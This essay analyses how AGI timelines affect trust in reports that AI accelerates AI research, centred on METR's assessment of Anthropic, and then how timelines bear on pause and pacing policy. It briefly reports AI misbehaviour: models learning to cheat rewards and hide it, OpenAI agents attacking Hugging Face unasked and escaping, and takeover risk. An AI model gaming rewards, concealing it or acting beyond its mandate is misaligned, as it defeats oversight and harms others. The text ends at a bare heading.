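Much of the evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is inside the companies that do the research. Outsiders usually have to decide how far to believe an account from the company or from someone it gave access to. Their expectations about when AGI will arrive affect that decision. This is reasonable up to a point, because a claim that fits what someone already has good reason to believe is more likely to be true.

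### Two readers of the same report

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the report if the claim is true) / (chance of the report if it is false)

Suppose a company reports that AI is strongly speeding up its research. The company would report this 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because it had misread its own data. The report therefore triples the odds that the claim is true. A believer in short timelines who starts out 60% confident in the claim has odds of 3 to 2, which become 9 to 2, or 82%. A sceptic who starts at 10% has odds of 1 to 9, which become 1 to 3, or 25%. Both have moved towards the claim, but they are now 57 percentage points apart instead of 50.

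If the sceptic sees an even chance that the company would report acceleration whatever the facts were, the probability of the report is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the claim is true and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 if it is false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.5, down from 3, so the sceptic's confidence in the claim rises to only 14%. A believer who trusts the company completely reaches 82% after reading the same report.

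Timelines can affect trust without anyone reasoning badly, even if the sceptic seems to have simply decided not to listen. Suppose both readers start with even odds that the company would report acceleration whether or not it was happening. After the report, the believer should raise that probability to 60% and the sceptic to 74%, so they now disagree about the company as well as about AI. The sceptic's estimate rises more because the report surprised them more, and one explanation for a surprising claim is that the company would have made it anyway.

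More reports from the same company add little evidence. Three independent reports from trusted sources would raise the sceptic's probability from 10% to 75%, while three from the suspect company would raise it to only 16%. After that, each new report from the company would slightly lower the probability, because an honest company would probably have reported a slow period by then.

A report that goes against the company's apparent habit has a much larger effect. A company that always claims acceleration would never report finding none, so a reader can take such a report at face value. In this example, it would cut the believer's 60% to 18%. The other way to bring the readers together is to find a source they both trust.

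### METR inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, came closer to that than anything before it. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work, held about 15 interviews and took no payment. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

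Zvi quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, staff numbers, surveys, and spending on running AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

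Those models are important to the result because the estimated speed-up rose as newer ones entered the data. The Indian Express lists three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5, and at 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR, which had the newest models, got 1.9 times.

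The 95% confidence interval around that figure, 1.5 to 2.8, understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. If METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed, the estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain, while 2.9 would mean Anthropic was making nearly three years of progress in one.

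METR judged overall, partly from evidence it couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the team agreed, but not everyone.

METR found an acceleration of only 1.4 times when it included models from every developer. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. The figures for Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the rivals' scores less reliable than Anthropic's. The published numbers fit both explanations, but sceptics of short timelines will find the first more natural and believers the second.

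People had already disagreed in this way about a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. In a discussion on Todd's newsletter, one person contrasted Ramez Naam's chart, where Mythos was on trend, with Anthropic's own index, where it seemed to represent about six months of progress in 2.2 months. Another pointed out that both used the same data from Anthropic. Naam had converted the scores to compare Mythos with models from OpenAI and Google. If a company has been behind the industry, its new model can be well ahead of the company's own trend and still be on the industry's trend.

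### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. If Anthropic's pace doubled, AI contributed 0.8 of the 1.0 increase, and without AI the company would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace. Progress with AI would then have been about 1.7 times as fast as without it.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on a figure. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but it thinks factors other than AI probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and with AI they now try far more of them.

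An acceleration of this size has happened before without anyone attributing it to AI doing research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the labs turned to reinforcement learning. A better training method can speed up a company's progress for a while, whether people or AI found it. So the 1.9 figure supports the claim that AI is speeding up research only to the extent that METR ruled out such causes, and most of its work on that question is not public.

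METR's estimate may also be too low. Infobae reports that METR allowed for the possibility that automating more research tasks would speed up progress further. But METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

### Reading the redactions

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose this and to say which conclusions depended on the removed material. METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

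Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

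This defence is also a claim about speed, because it implies that the company has an unusual method to protect. A believer may take the redactions as a sign that Anthropic has found something important. A sceptic may answer that every company protects its methods, even those that don't work very well.

Zvi thinks METR implied that it has a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to make publicly. METR's own description is more cautious. The hidden evidence convinced most of the people who saw it that progress had roughly doubled, but METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

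Readers who can't see the evidence can still look at METR's record. In 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI tools. METR reported that their tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it was making them faster. Publishing that result shows that METR doesn't report acceleration regardless of what it finds. Its researchers also hadn't expected much acceleration at Anthropic, so the result there wasn't simply what they had hoped or feared to see.

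But METR depends on companies for access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a worry among researchers that the leading labs can influence outside reviews by restricting what reviewers see and publish. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools. It said they could publish assessments of its risks and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. This arrangement should make METR's later work easier to trust than the November assessment, though reviewers who want to keep their access still have an incentive to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

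### The claims METR checked

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's statements about automated research before the November assessment. In May it reviewed a February risk report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. That argument depended on the model not being able to do much research on its own. METR criticized the evidence even though Anthropic was playing down its AI's abilities.

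METR thought Anthropic's survey of its own staff was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small and the questions were crude. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and in its argument it had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence.

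METR still accepted the conclusion because it had other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in the important fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. In terms of Bayes' rule, METR updated mostly on this evidence and very little on Anthropic's survey. People arguing about AI companies often show that a company's evidence is poor and conclude that its claim is false, without considering other evidence for the claim.

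METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic's case relied substantially on evidence the public couldn't see, including the survey, internal tests and monitoring. Anyone who read only the public version couldn't have told how weak the survey was.

In the public version of its next risk report, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

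The public sentence could be defended as literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR thought "roughly two" would have told readers more, and KSL quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

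This is the best available evidence of how Anthropic's public statements compare with what it believes, because an outsider read both versions. The difference between them was the opposite of what someone would expect if they assumed that AI companies always exaggerate their progress.

### Why the same company can claim 2, 4, 8 and 12

People who want to show that AI is or isn't transforming research can choose from several similar-sounding statistics that measure different things.

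| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 12 times | Anthropic staff's guesses, in October 2026, at how much faster the best internal model makes them |
| 8 times | Code merged per person per day at Anthropic in spring 2026 and in 2021–2024 |
| 4 times | Anthropic staff's estimates of their productivity with and without Claude Mythos |
| 1.9 times | Growth in the index scores of Anthropic's models after and before October 2025 |
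| 1.4 times | The same kind of comparison with every developer's models |

The largest figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, where staff voted with emoji. It was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to the Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little thought.

The twelvefold and roughly twofold speedups could both be right. If AI made 55% of the work of improving models twelve times as fast but didn't speed up the rest, such as waiting for training runs, the whole process would go about twice as fast. It is therefore wrong for a believer to quote the twelvefold figure as the pace of progress, or for a sceptic to say the doubling proves that staff imagined the larger speedup.

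METR's 2025 trial gives sceptics a good reason to discount what people say about their own productivity. In a forum discussion that wunan started about an earlier Anthropic model, someone quoted a thread about the company's report that heavy users felt twice as productive. The thread's writer suspected the figure was inflated, but noted that, taken at face value, it would mean even the most aggressive scenarios had underestimated progress. One reader replied, "I basically just don't believe it", and cited METR's trial. Because that trial used tools from early 2025, by late 2026 it is very little evidence of how much current agents help, though it is still evidence that people misjudge their own speed.

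Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds more carefully to the claimed 4x productivity gain. The author takes the claim literally to mean that Anthropic benefits as much from AI as it would if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours' work in every hour, in meetings as well as in programming. The author thinks this is very unlikely, and says that believing it would radically shorten their timelines.

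In this case, the author's timeline affects how they read the company's claim. The two can't both be right, so the author keeps the timeline and doubts the claim. That is reasonable as long as the author would revise the timeline given better evidence for the claim, and they have said publicly that they would.

The eightfold increase in code is a count, not a guess, but people disagree about what it implies. Kwa (2026) argues from it that researchers' output has doubled, which supports the idea that AI helps a lot, but he warns that the conclusion is his own and that others at METR disagree. He adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. A reader of Kwa's note objected that making code easier to produce lets a company test more product ideas without making the ideas any better. Kwa also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If AI writes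 longer programs to do the same job, or programs that people soon throw away, research could have increased much less than code.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to use judgement in choosing goals. Most of the figures in the table measure how much work Claude carries out, while Anthropic's automation index tries to measure who is in charge of the work. The index is the source of the company's claim that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic put the share at under 1% as recently as February, though it used its own models to make the ratings. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended this trend and projected that Claude would be leading research by mid-2027 and plausibly be near full automation by the end of that year. Someone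 who doubts that Claude can judge its own contribution has no reason to extend the trend.

### OpenAI's two reports

In September, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI had set this goal the previous autumn, with a deadline of September 2026. So the company chose the target, defined what would count as reaching it, and judged that it had succeeded on time. But OpenAI also reported in the same announcement that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed.

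OpenAI said it published the figures so that the public could take part in an informed debate about how AI develops. The figures include how often its product needs help, which companies don't usually advertise, although a cynic may still see them as an advertisement.

Readers could also interpret the 18 November update in two ways. People who expect AGI soon could point to the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks, which had doubled since March to 46%, while Naam pointed out that agents are reliable only on short tasks.

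The update also put OpenAI's rate of progress at 16.4 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, the best score from any company has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher. If OpenAI had sped up from 14 points a year by as much as METR estimates for Anthropic, it would be gaining nearly 27 points a year.

A reader who suspects AI companies of exaggerating should give this figure more weight than most company claims, because a company that wanted to impress investors would have looked for a bigger one. The figure counts against the idea that AI had by then doubled the pace of progress at every leading lab. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which may have had more room to catch up or may use AI better. A believer can reply that the index rises steadily even when the models gain very important abilities. If so,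 a jump in Anthropic's version of the index is also weaker evidence of an intelligence explosion.

### Who changed their mind

METR's assessment changed quite a lot of minds, which suggests that people's AGI timelines don't fully determine how they read company claims.

| Who | View before the assessment | View after it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 | Probably in 2027 |
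| Lifland | Median of about 2030 for the same milestone | Probably in 2027 |
| METR's team | Not much acceleration | About twice the old pace |
| Patel | AGI not right around the corner | Shorter timeline |
| Mowshowitz | Expected roughly this result | Minor changes |
| Naam | Self-improvement much too weak to sustain itself | Still sceptical in late November |

Lifland's change is the most informative because we can roughly measure it. If his median of 2030 left a 20% chance that the milestone would arrive by the end of 2027 (the 20% is a guess), he needed evidence that multiplied his odds by at least four to think it more likely than not. That is more than the threefold ratio in the opening example. He and Kokotajlo must have trusted METR a lot, or had other evidence pointing the same way.

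Zvi made only small updates because he already believed what people inside the labs were saying. He thought that anyone who made a large update had probably made a mistake earlier. This is partly right, since someone who already trusted the insiders had little left to learn from METR. But the insiders worked for the companies and METR didn't, so someone who didn't trust the insiders had good reason to wait for METR, even if the insiders turn out to have been telling the truth.

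Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but describes the assessment as her colleagues' work, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Paul Christiano, of OpenAI's board, was alarmed too. Both had spent years thinking about fast AI progress before this evidence appeared, so their alarm reflects how they read the evidence more than how strong it is.

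By Bayes' rule, people in the middle should move most. Evidence that triples the odds takes someone from 37% to 64%, a change of 27 points, but it moves someone at 95% by only three points and someone at 2% by less than four. That fits Zvi and Naam fairly well, so their steadiness isn't evidence that either of them ignored the report. Moving people who start that far from the middle would take a much larger or more public body of evidence.

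Examples from a few well-known commentators don't show how common this is, though. Many of them know one another, and people whose views changed had more reason to write about it than people whose views didn't. Readers also sometimes draw conclusions that METR didn't. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that many people had taken METR's first time-horizon study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. In that writer's view, the study offered little evidence about AGI, and that evidence counted against the most aggressive forecasts.

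### What psychologists have found

Psychologists have studied how people read evidence that contradicts their beliefs, mostly in politics. In the classic experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper (*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, 1979) recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they don't. Students on each side thought the study that agreed with them was better done, and many said the reading had strengthened their original view.

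Part of this result has held up well. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan*, a 2019 review of 51 experiments by Ditto and colleagues, found that liberals and conservatives both rate the same information more favourably when it suits their politics, and to about the same degree.

The claim that mixed evidence drives people further apart has held up much less well. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, Guess and Coppock (2018) tested it with three large survey experiments, one of them about the death penalty, and found that people on both sides generally moved in the direction of the evidence they read. If this carries over to AI, a sceptic who reads METR's assessment should become a little less sceptical, even if they find more faults in it than a believer does.

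Finding more faults in a claim that seems unlikely can also be reasonable rather than biased. A physicist rightly checks a report of a perpetual-motion machine harder than a report that a kettle has boiled. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that many of the standard experiments can't distinguish this sort of reasoning from wishful thinking, because people who differ in what they want to be true usually also differ in what they already believe.

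These experiments weren't about AI. To measure the link between timelines and trust, researchers could ask people for their timelines, then show each person one version of a report on a company's progress. Some versions would claim acceleration and others none, and each would be randomly attributed to Anthropic, METR or a university. If people with short timelines found every report of acceleration more convincing than sceptics did, regardless of its attributed source, that would show that their beliefs affect how they judge evidence. If the two groups differed only on reports attributed to the company, the disagreement would be about trust. To detect wishful thinking, the researchers would also have to ask people what they hoped was true, because many people with short timelines are terrified of being right.

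### What the companies stand to gain

Anthropic had a strong financial reason to appear to be making rapid progress in November, because investors will pay more for a company whose product helps build its successor. It planned to list its shares later that month, in what KSL said could be the biggest public offering ever.

Anthropic also had a reason to make its research pace look slow. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for handling dangerous abilities, imposes extra duties if the pace of research doubles, and a company just below that threshold avoids them. The August report's phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" fits that motive, but a careful company would also write it if its best estimate was 1.97 and it thought that was probably too high.

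Whether METR's figures reach the line depends on how much of the acceleration counts. If all of it counts, twice the old pace reaches the line, as Cotra concluded. If only the part that AI causes counts, METR's central guesses put Anthropic at about 1.7 times, which is still below the line. With this much uncertainty, a company could defend either reading.

Amodei was asking the industry to slow down while METR did its work, and evidence of acceleration makes that request more persuasive. OpenAI was in a similar position. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules in a warning published alongside its September figures. A critic would see a warning that a product may be too powerful as another way to sell it. But a company that only wanted to sell its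 product wouldn't normally ask for laws to restrict it, unless it expected them to hurt its competitors more.

Because a company may have motives both to report acceleration and to deny it, a reader can't simply discount its claims. Suppose there is a one in four chance that a company would report acceleration regardless, a one in four chance that it would deny acceleration regardless, and an even chance that it is honest. A report of acceleration then multiplies the odds by 1.75, raising the sceptic's estimate from 10% to 16%, while a denial halves the odds. Both statements are still evidence, but weaker evidence than they would be from a company with nothing at stake.

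A claim deserves more belief when it places a greater burden on the company making it. McCandlish promised in November that within weeks Anthropic would publish an analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against the Responsible Scaling Policy. If Anthropic reports that it has crossed the policy's threshold, it takes on extra duties, so that report would be more credible than a general claim that Claude is transforming research. If it reports that it is still just under the threshold, readers will need to see how it got that result.

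## What timelines do and do not settle about policy

People who expect AGI soon usually want governments to act soon. Their argument has three steps:

1. AGI may arrive within a few years.
2. Laws and technical safeguards take longer than that to put in place.
3. So work on them has to start now.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei supported the second step by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He wrote that over four years AI had gone from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

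The argument for starting on a law now works only because AGI's arrival date is uncertain, so the law may still be in time. If AGI were certain to arrive in three years and the law took five, starting today would achieve nothing.

Two people with that uncertainty might both have log-normal forecasts with a sigma of 1, but one has a median wait of 4 years and the other 8. A government can start work on a safeguard now or in two years. Waiting does harm only if AGI arrives after the safeguard would have been ready had work started now, but before it is ready with the later start. The table gives the probability of this under each forecast.

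| Time the safeguard takes | Median wait of 4 years | Median wait of 8 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 30% | 14% |
| 5 years | 12% | 13% |

The two people should feel almost equally rushed about a safeguard that takes five years, because the one with the short timeline thinks AGI will probably arrive before it is finished, whenever the work starts. Short timelines mainly add urgency to quick measures.

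The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that "passing laws can take time, and AI is advancing very quickly". He therefore wants companies to agree on voluntary standards while legislators work.

### What the argument leaves out

A predicted date for AGI is a reason to act only if AGI would be dangerous, the danger would come too quickly for governments to respond once they see it, and the proposed policy would reduce the danger. People with the same timeline disagree about all three conditions.

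In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of three lectures, Paul Christiano (2026) says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance would be "something like a coin flip", though he admits that no quantitative model supports this number. He bases his concern on how companies train AI. Training rewards high scores, so models learn to pursue them and sometimes cheat to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to hide it better.

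Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist commentator, expects recursive self-improvement within a year and thinks AI may already be smarter than any individual person. Yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He told Shapira in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that somebody has to pay for every data centre, so the market will stop any one AI from taking control of the future.

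Many experts accept a weaker claim about danger. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI's model going rogue* reports an MIT survey of 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk a better than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe before 2030. But the survey counted losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a bad enough cyberattack could cause those without any AI taking over.

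The premise about speed concerns takeoff, or how quickly the world changes after AGI. Governments can watch and adjust if the change takes twenty years, but if it takes six months, they will have to rely on what they prepared beforehand.

Whether a slowdown can work depends on factors largely unrelated to when AGI arrives. One obstacle is the prisoner's dilemma named in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), in which each lab may prefer that all of them slow down but lose by slowing down alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

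Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, discusses a mathematical model in which the outcome depends on trust. With low trust, rational companies always race to ruin. With intermediate trust, they may either race or stop at once, and with high trust, endless racing becomes very unlikely. To see why, suppose in a simplified example with invented payoffs that each of two companies gets 10 if both stop, 0 if it stops alone, and 4 if it races, whatever the other does. A company does better by stopping only if the chance that its rival will stop too is above 40%. Inspectors inside both companies could make each more confident that the other will stop, without changing anyone's timeline.

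### When a timeline changes the decision

A simple rule helps to separate the policies on which timelines matter from the rest. Let *p* be the chance that AGI arrives early enough for the policy to matter, *L* the loss the policy would avoid if it does, and *C* the policy's cost. The rule is to act if

*p* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the loss avoided is 100, in whatever units the cost is in.

| Cost of the policy | Chance of early AGI needed | Someone at 10% | Someone at 40% |
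|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 5% | Acts | Acts |
| 20 | More than 20% | Doesn't act | Acts |
| 50 | More than 50% | Doesn't act | Doesn't act |

These two people disagree only about the policy that costs 20. Both can support the cheaper policy and reject the more expensive one, and arguing about when AGI will arrive would change neither decision.

Policies in the first row are easy to find. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they still want governments to prepare. One of their tests for a policy is that it should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely. They recommend making AI research more visible to the government and developing technology to verify agreements between parties that don't trust each other. In November 2025, AI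 Futures Project published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, written with Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world slowly. Both sides agreed that transparency, auditing and reporting were worth having.

Williams is a sceptic, but he thinks the chance that superintelligence is coming soon should "weigh heavily on collective decision making". In the rule's terms, his *p* is low but still too high to ignore.

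The 100 in the example depends on further judgements. It might come from a 10% chance that early AGI ends in disaster, a policy that halves this chance, and a loss of 2,000 if disaster happens. Now suppose the person at 40% thinks the chance of disaster is only 1%. The loss avoided falls to 10, and *p* × *L* to 4. This person rejects even the cheapest policy, while the one at 10%, who still believes in the larger danger, accepts it. Their decisions differ in this direction because they disagree tenfold about the danger and only fourfold about timelines.

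Some policies take effect only when AI reaches a stated level. Fist and Khan suggest setting thresholds for dangerous automated research and, if AI crosses one, giving companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to making automation safer. Most of the cost then arises only if AGI is close, so the condition for acting becomes

*p* × *L* > *p* × *C*

and *p* cancels. Apart from the small cost of preparing the rule, people with very different timelines should agree on such a policy, as long as they agree about the danger and the cost of responding to it. The same goes for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*. A ban on a machine nobody can build costs very little until somebody can, unless it also stops research with other uses.

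Threshold policies also remain defensible if a forecast is wrong. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz expects some people to declare all warnings about AI discredited if 2027 passes quietly. That wouldn't discredit a law that takes effect when AI reaches a certain capability, because the law isn't tied to a date.

A plan to stop AI once it reaches a threshold works only if somebody notices when it does and can then stop it. In August, METR and Anthropic gave quite different descriptions of where Anthropic stood relative to a doubled pace of research, even though both had the private data. People who want to slow down immediately often hold that view because they doubt that anyone could stop later.

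### Pausing, pacing and racing on the same timeline

Christiano belongs to this group. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if there is no slowdown. Even allowing for likely precautions, he puts the risk of losing control of AI during that year closer to 10% than 1%. His case for slowing down now is largely about security. If a company built a dangerous model and held it back, someone might steal it, and the company would then be in a close race with a less careful rival. He wants better security and oversight in place before stopping becomes most important.

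The AI Futures Project goes further. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seems determined to compete regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing the race.

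In *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), the group had already described the outcome it hopes for, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Semafor, in *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, wrote that the plan read a bit like a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly set politics and greed aside. A shorter or longer timeline wouldn't remove this doubt about whether the policy could work.

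Staff at the frontier labs asked for much less in July 2026. In an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatures and stresses that the signatories asked for preparation and did not yet call for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) names Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

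"Pace" and "pause" are easy to confuse. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes. Pacing means not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until the driver can switch it off. Someone could sign the letter while hoping that AI continues to improve at its present speed. Newspapers had made the same mistake in June, when they reported that Anthropic had called for a pause. As ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* complained, the company had only said it would be good for the world to have the option of a pause.

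By September, Amodei wanted an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over much of the internet. His plan starts with outside evaluators inside each company, then adds limits that companies in democracies agree on, and ends with an attempt at global coordination.

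He also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their dangers was like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from current models. If a society can delay AI development only for a limited time, it should do so when researchers would learn the most from an extra year of safety work, which may not be as early as possible.

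Amodei thought "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. Lifland thinks many years are needed, far longer than America's lead over China, so he considers an international agreement nearly essential. Both expect very powerful AI soon, but they disagree mainly about how long it takes to make it safe, which is the second step of the urgency argument.

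In November, Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. The training delay Anthropic announced is narrower than a pause. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, but continued smaller-scale research. Altman and Brockman responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

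### Those who reject a slowdown

Donald Trump's stated reason is competition. He told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Anybody who thinks the first country to build AGI will dominate the others has a stronger reason to race if AGI is close. Short timelines can therefore support either a slowdown or a race, depending on whether a person fears AGI or a rival country more. But in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped, Trump also floated further controls on AI, Semafor reported.

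Jensen Huang also disagreed with Amodei's call, according to The Indian Express, which doesn't give his reasons. He had the shortest possible timeline, since he had announced that AGI had already arrived. He also sells chips to the companies that would have to slow down.

Some of the opposition comes from China, whose cooperation a slowdown would need. The state newspaper *Global Times*, quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of global AI governance. Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to chips, so China has reason to be suspicious whatever it believes about AGI.

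In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo responds to the worry about China by suggesting that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. He thinks Chinese progress mostly follows American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is wrong, the United States would lose some of its lead and gain little safety.

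### Regulation without a short timeline

Gary Marcus doesn't think AGI is close, but he has wanted strong regulation for years. In May 2023, he told a US Senate committee that AI should go through a safety review before wide release, much as medicines do. He points to harms from unreliable systems that companies already sell, and these harms don't depend on AGI. If anything, a long timeline strengthens his case, because people would have to live with unreliable AI for longer.

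Arvind Narayanan and Kapoor, who also expect slow change, prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks and accidents from many sources. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue against trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because this concentrates power and creates single points of failure. They think a drastic policy can itself add to the danger, and the simple rule leaves this out unless *C* includes such effects.

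In *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Shapira describes Stephen Casper, who is about to join Harvard as a professor of public policy, as "anti-timelines" and relatively unworried that a rogue superintelligence will kill everybody. Casper nevertheless supports a pause because he fears that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public weaker. He would even halt research on aligning superintelligence with its creators' goals, work that most people with short timelines consider urgent.

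| Who | View of the timeline | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | One in three chance of superintelligence within a year | Slow down now |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher probably in 2027 | Pause, then seek a deal with China |
| Amodei | Very powerful AI within a few years | Slow down without halting |
| Huang | AGI has arrived | No slowdown |
| Marcus | AGI isn't close | Safety review before release |
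| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation takes decades | Resilience |
| Casper | "Anti-timelines" | Pause |

A reader couldn't tell which policies someone in the table supports from their timeline alone. But I chose these people because they differ, so the table can't show how often other people with similar timelines support similar policies.

### Whether timelines predict attitudes

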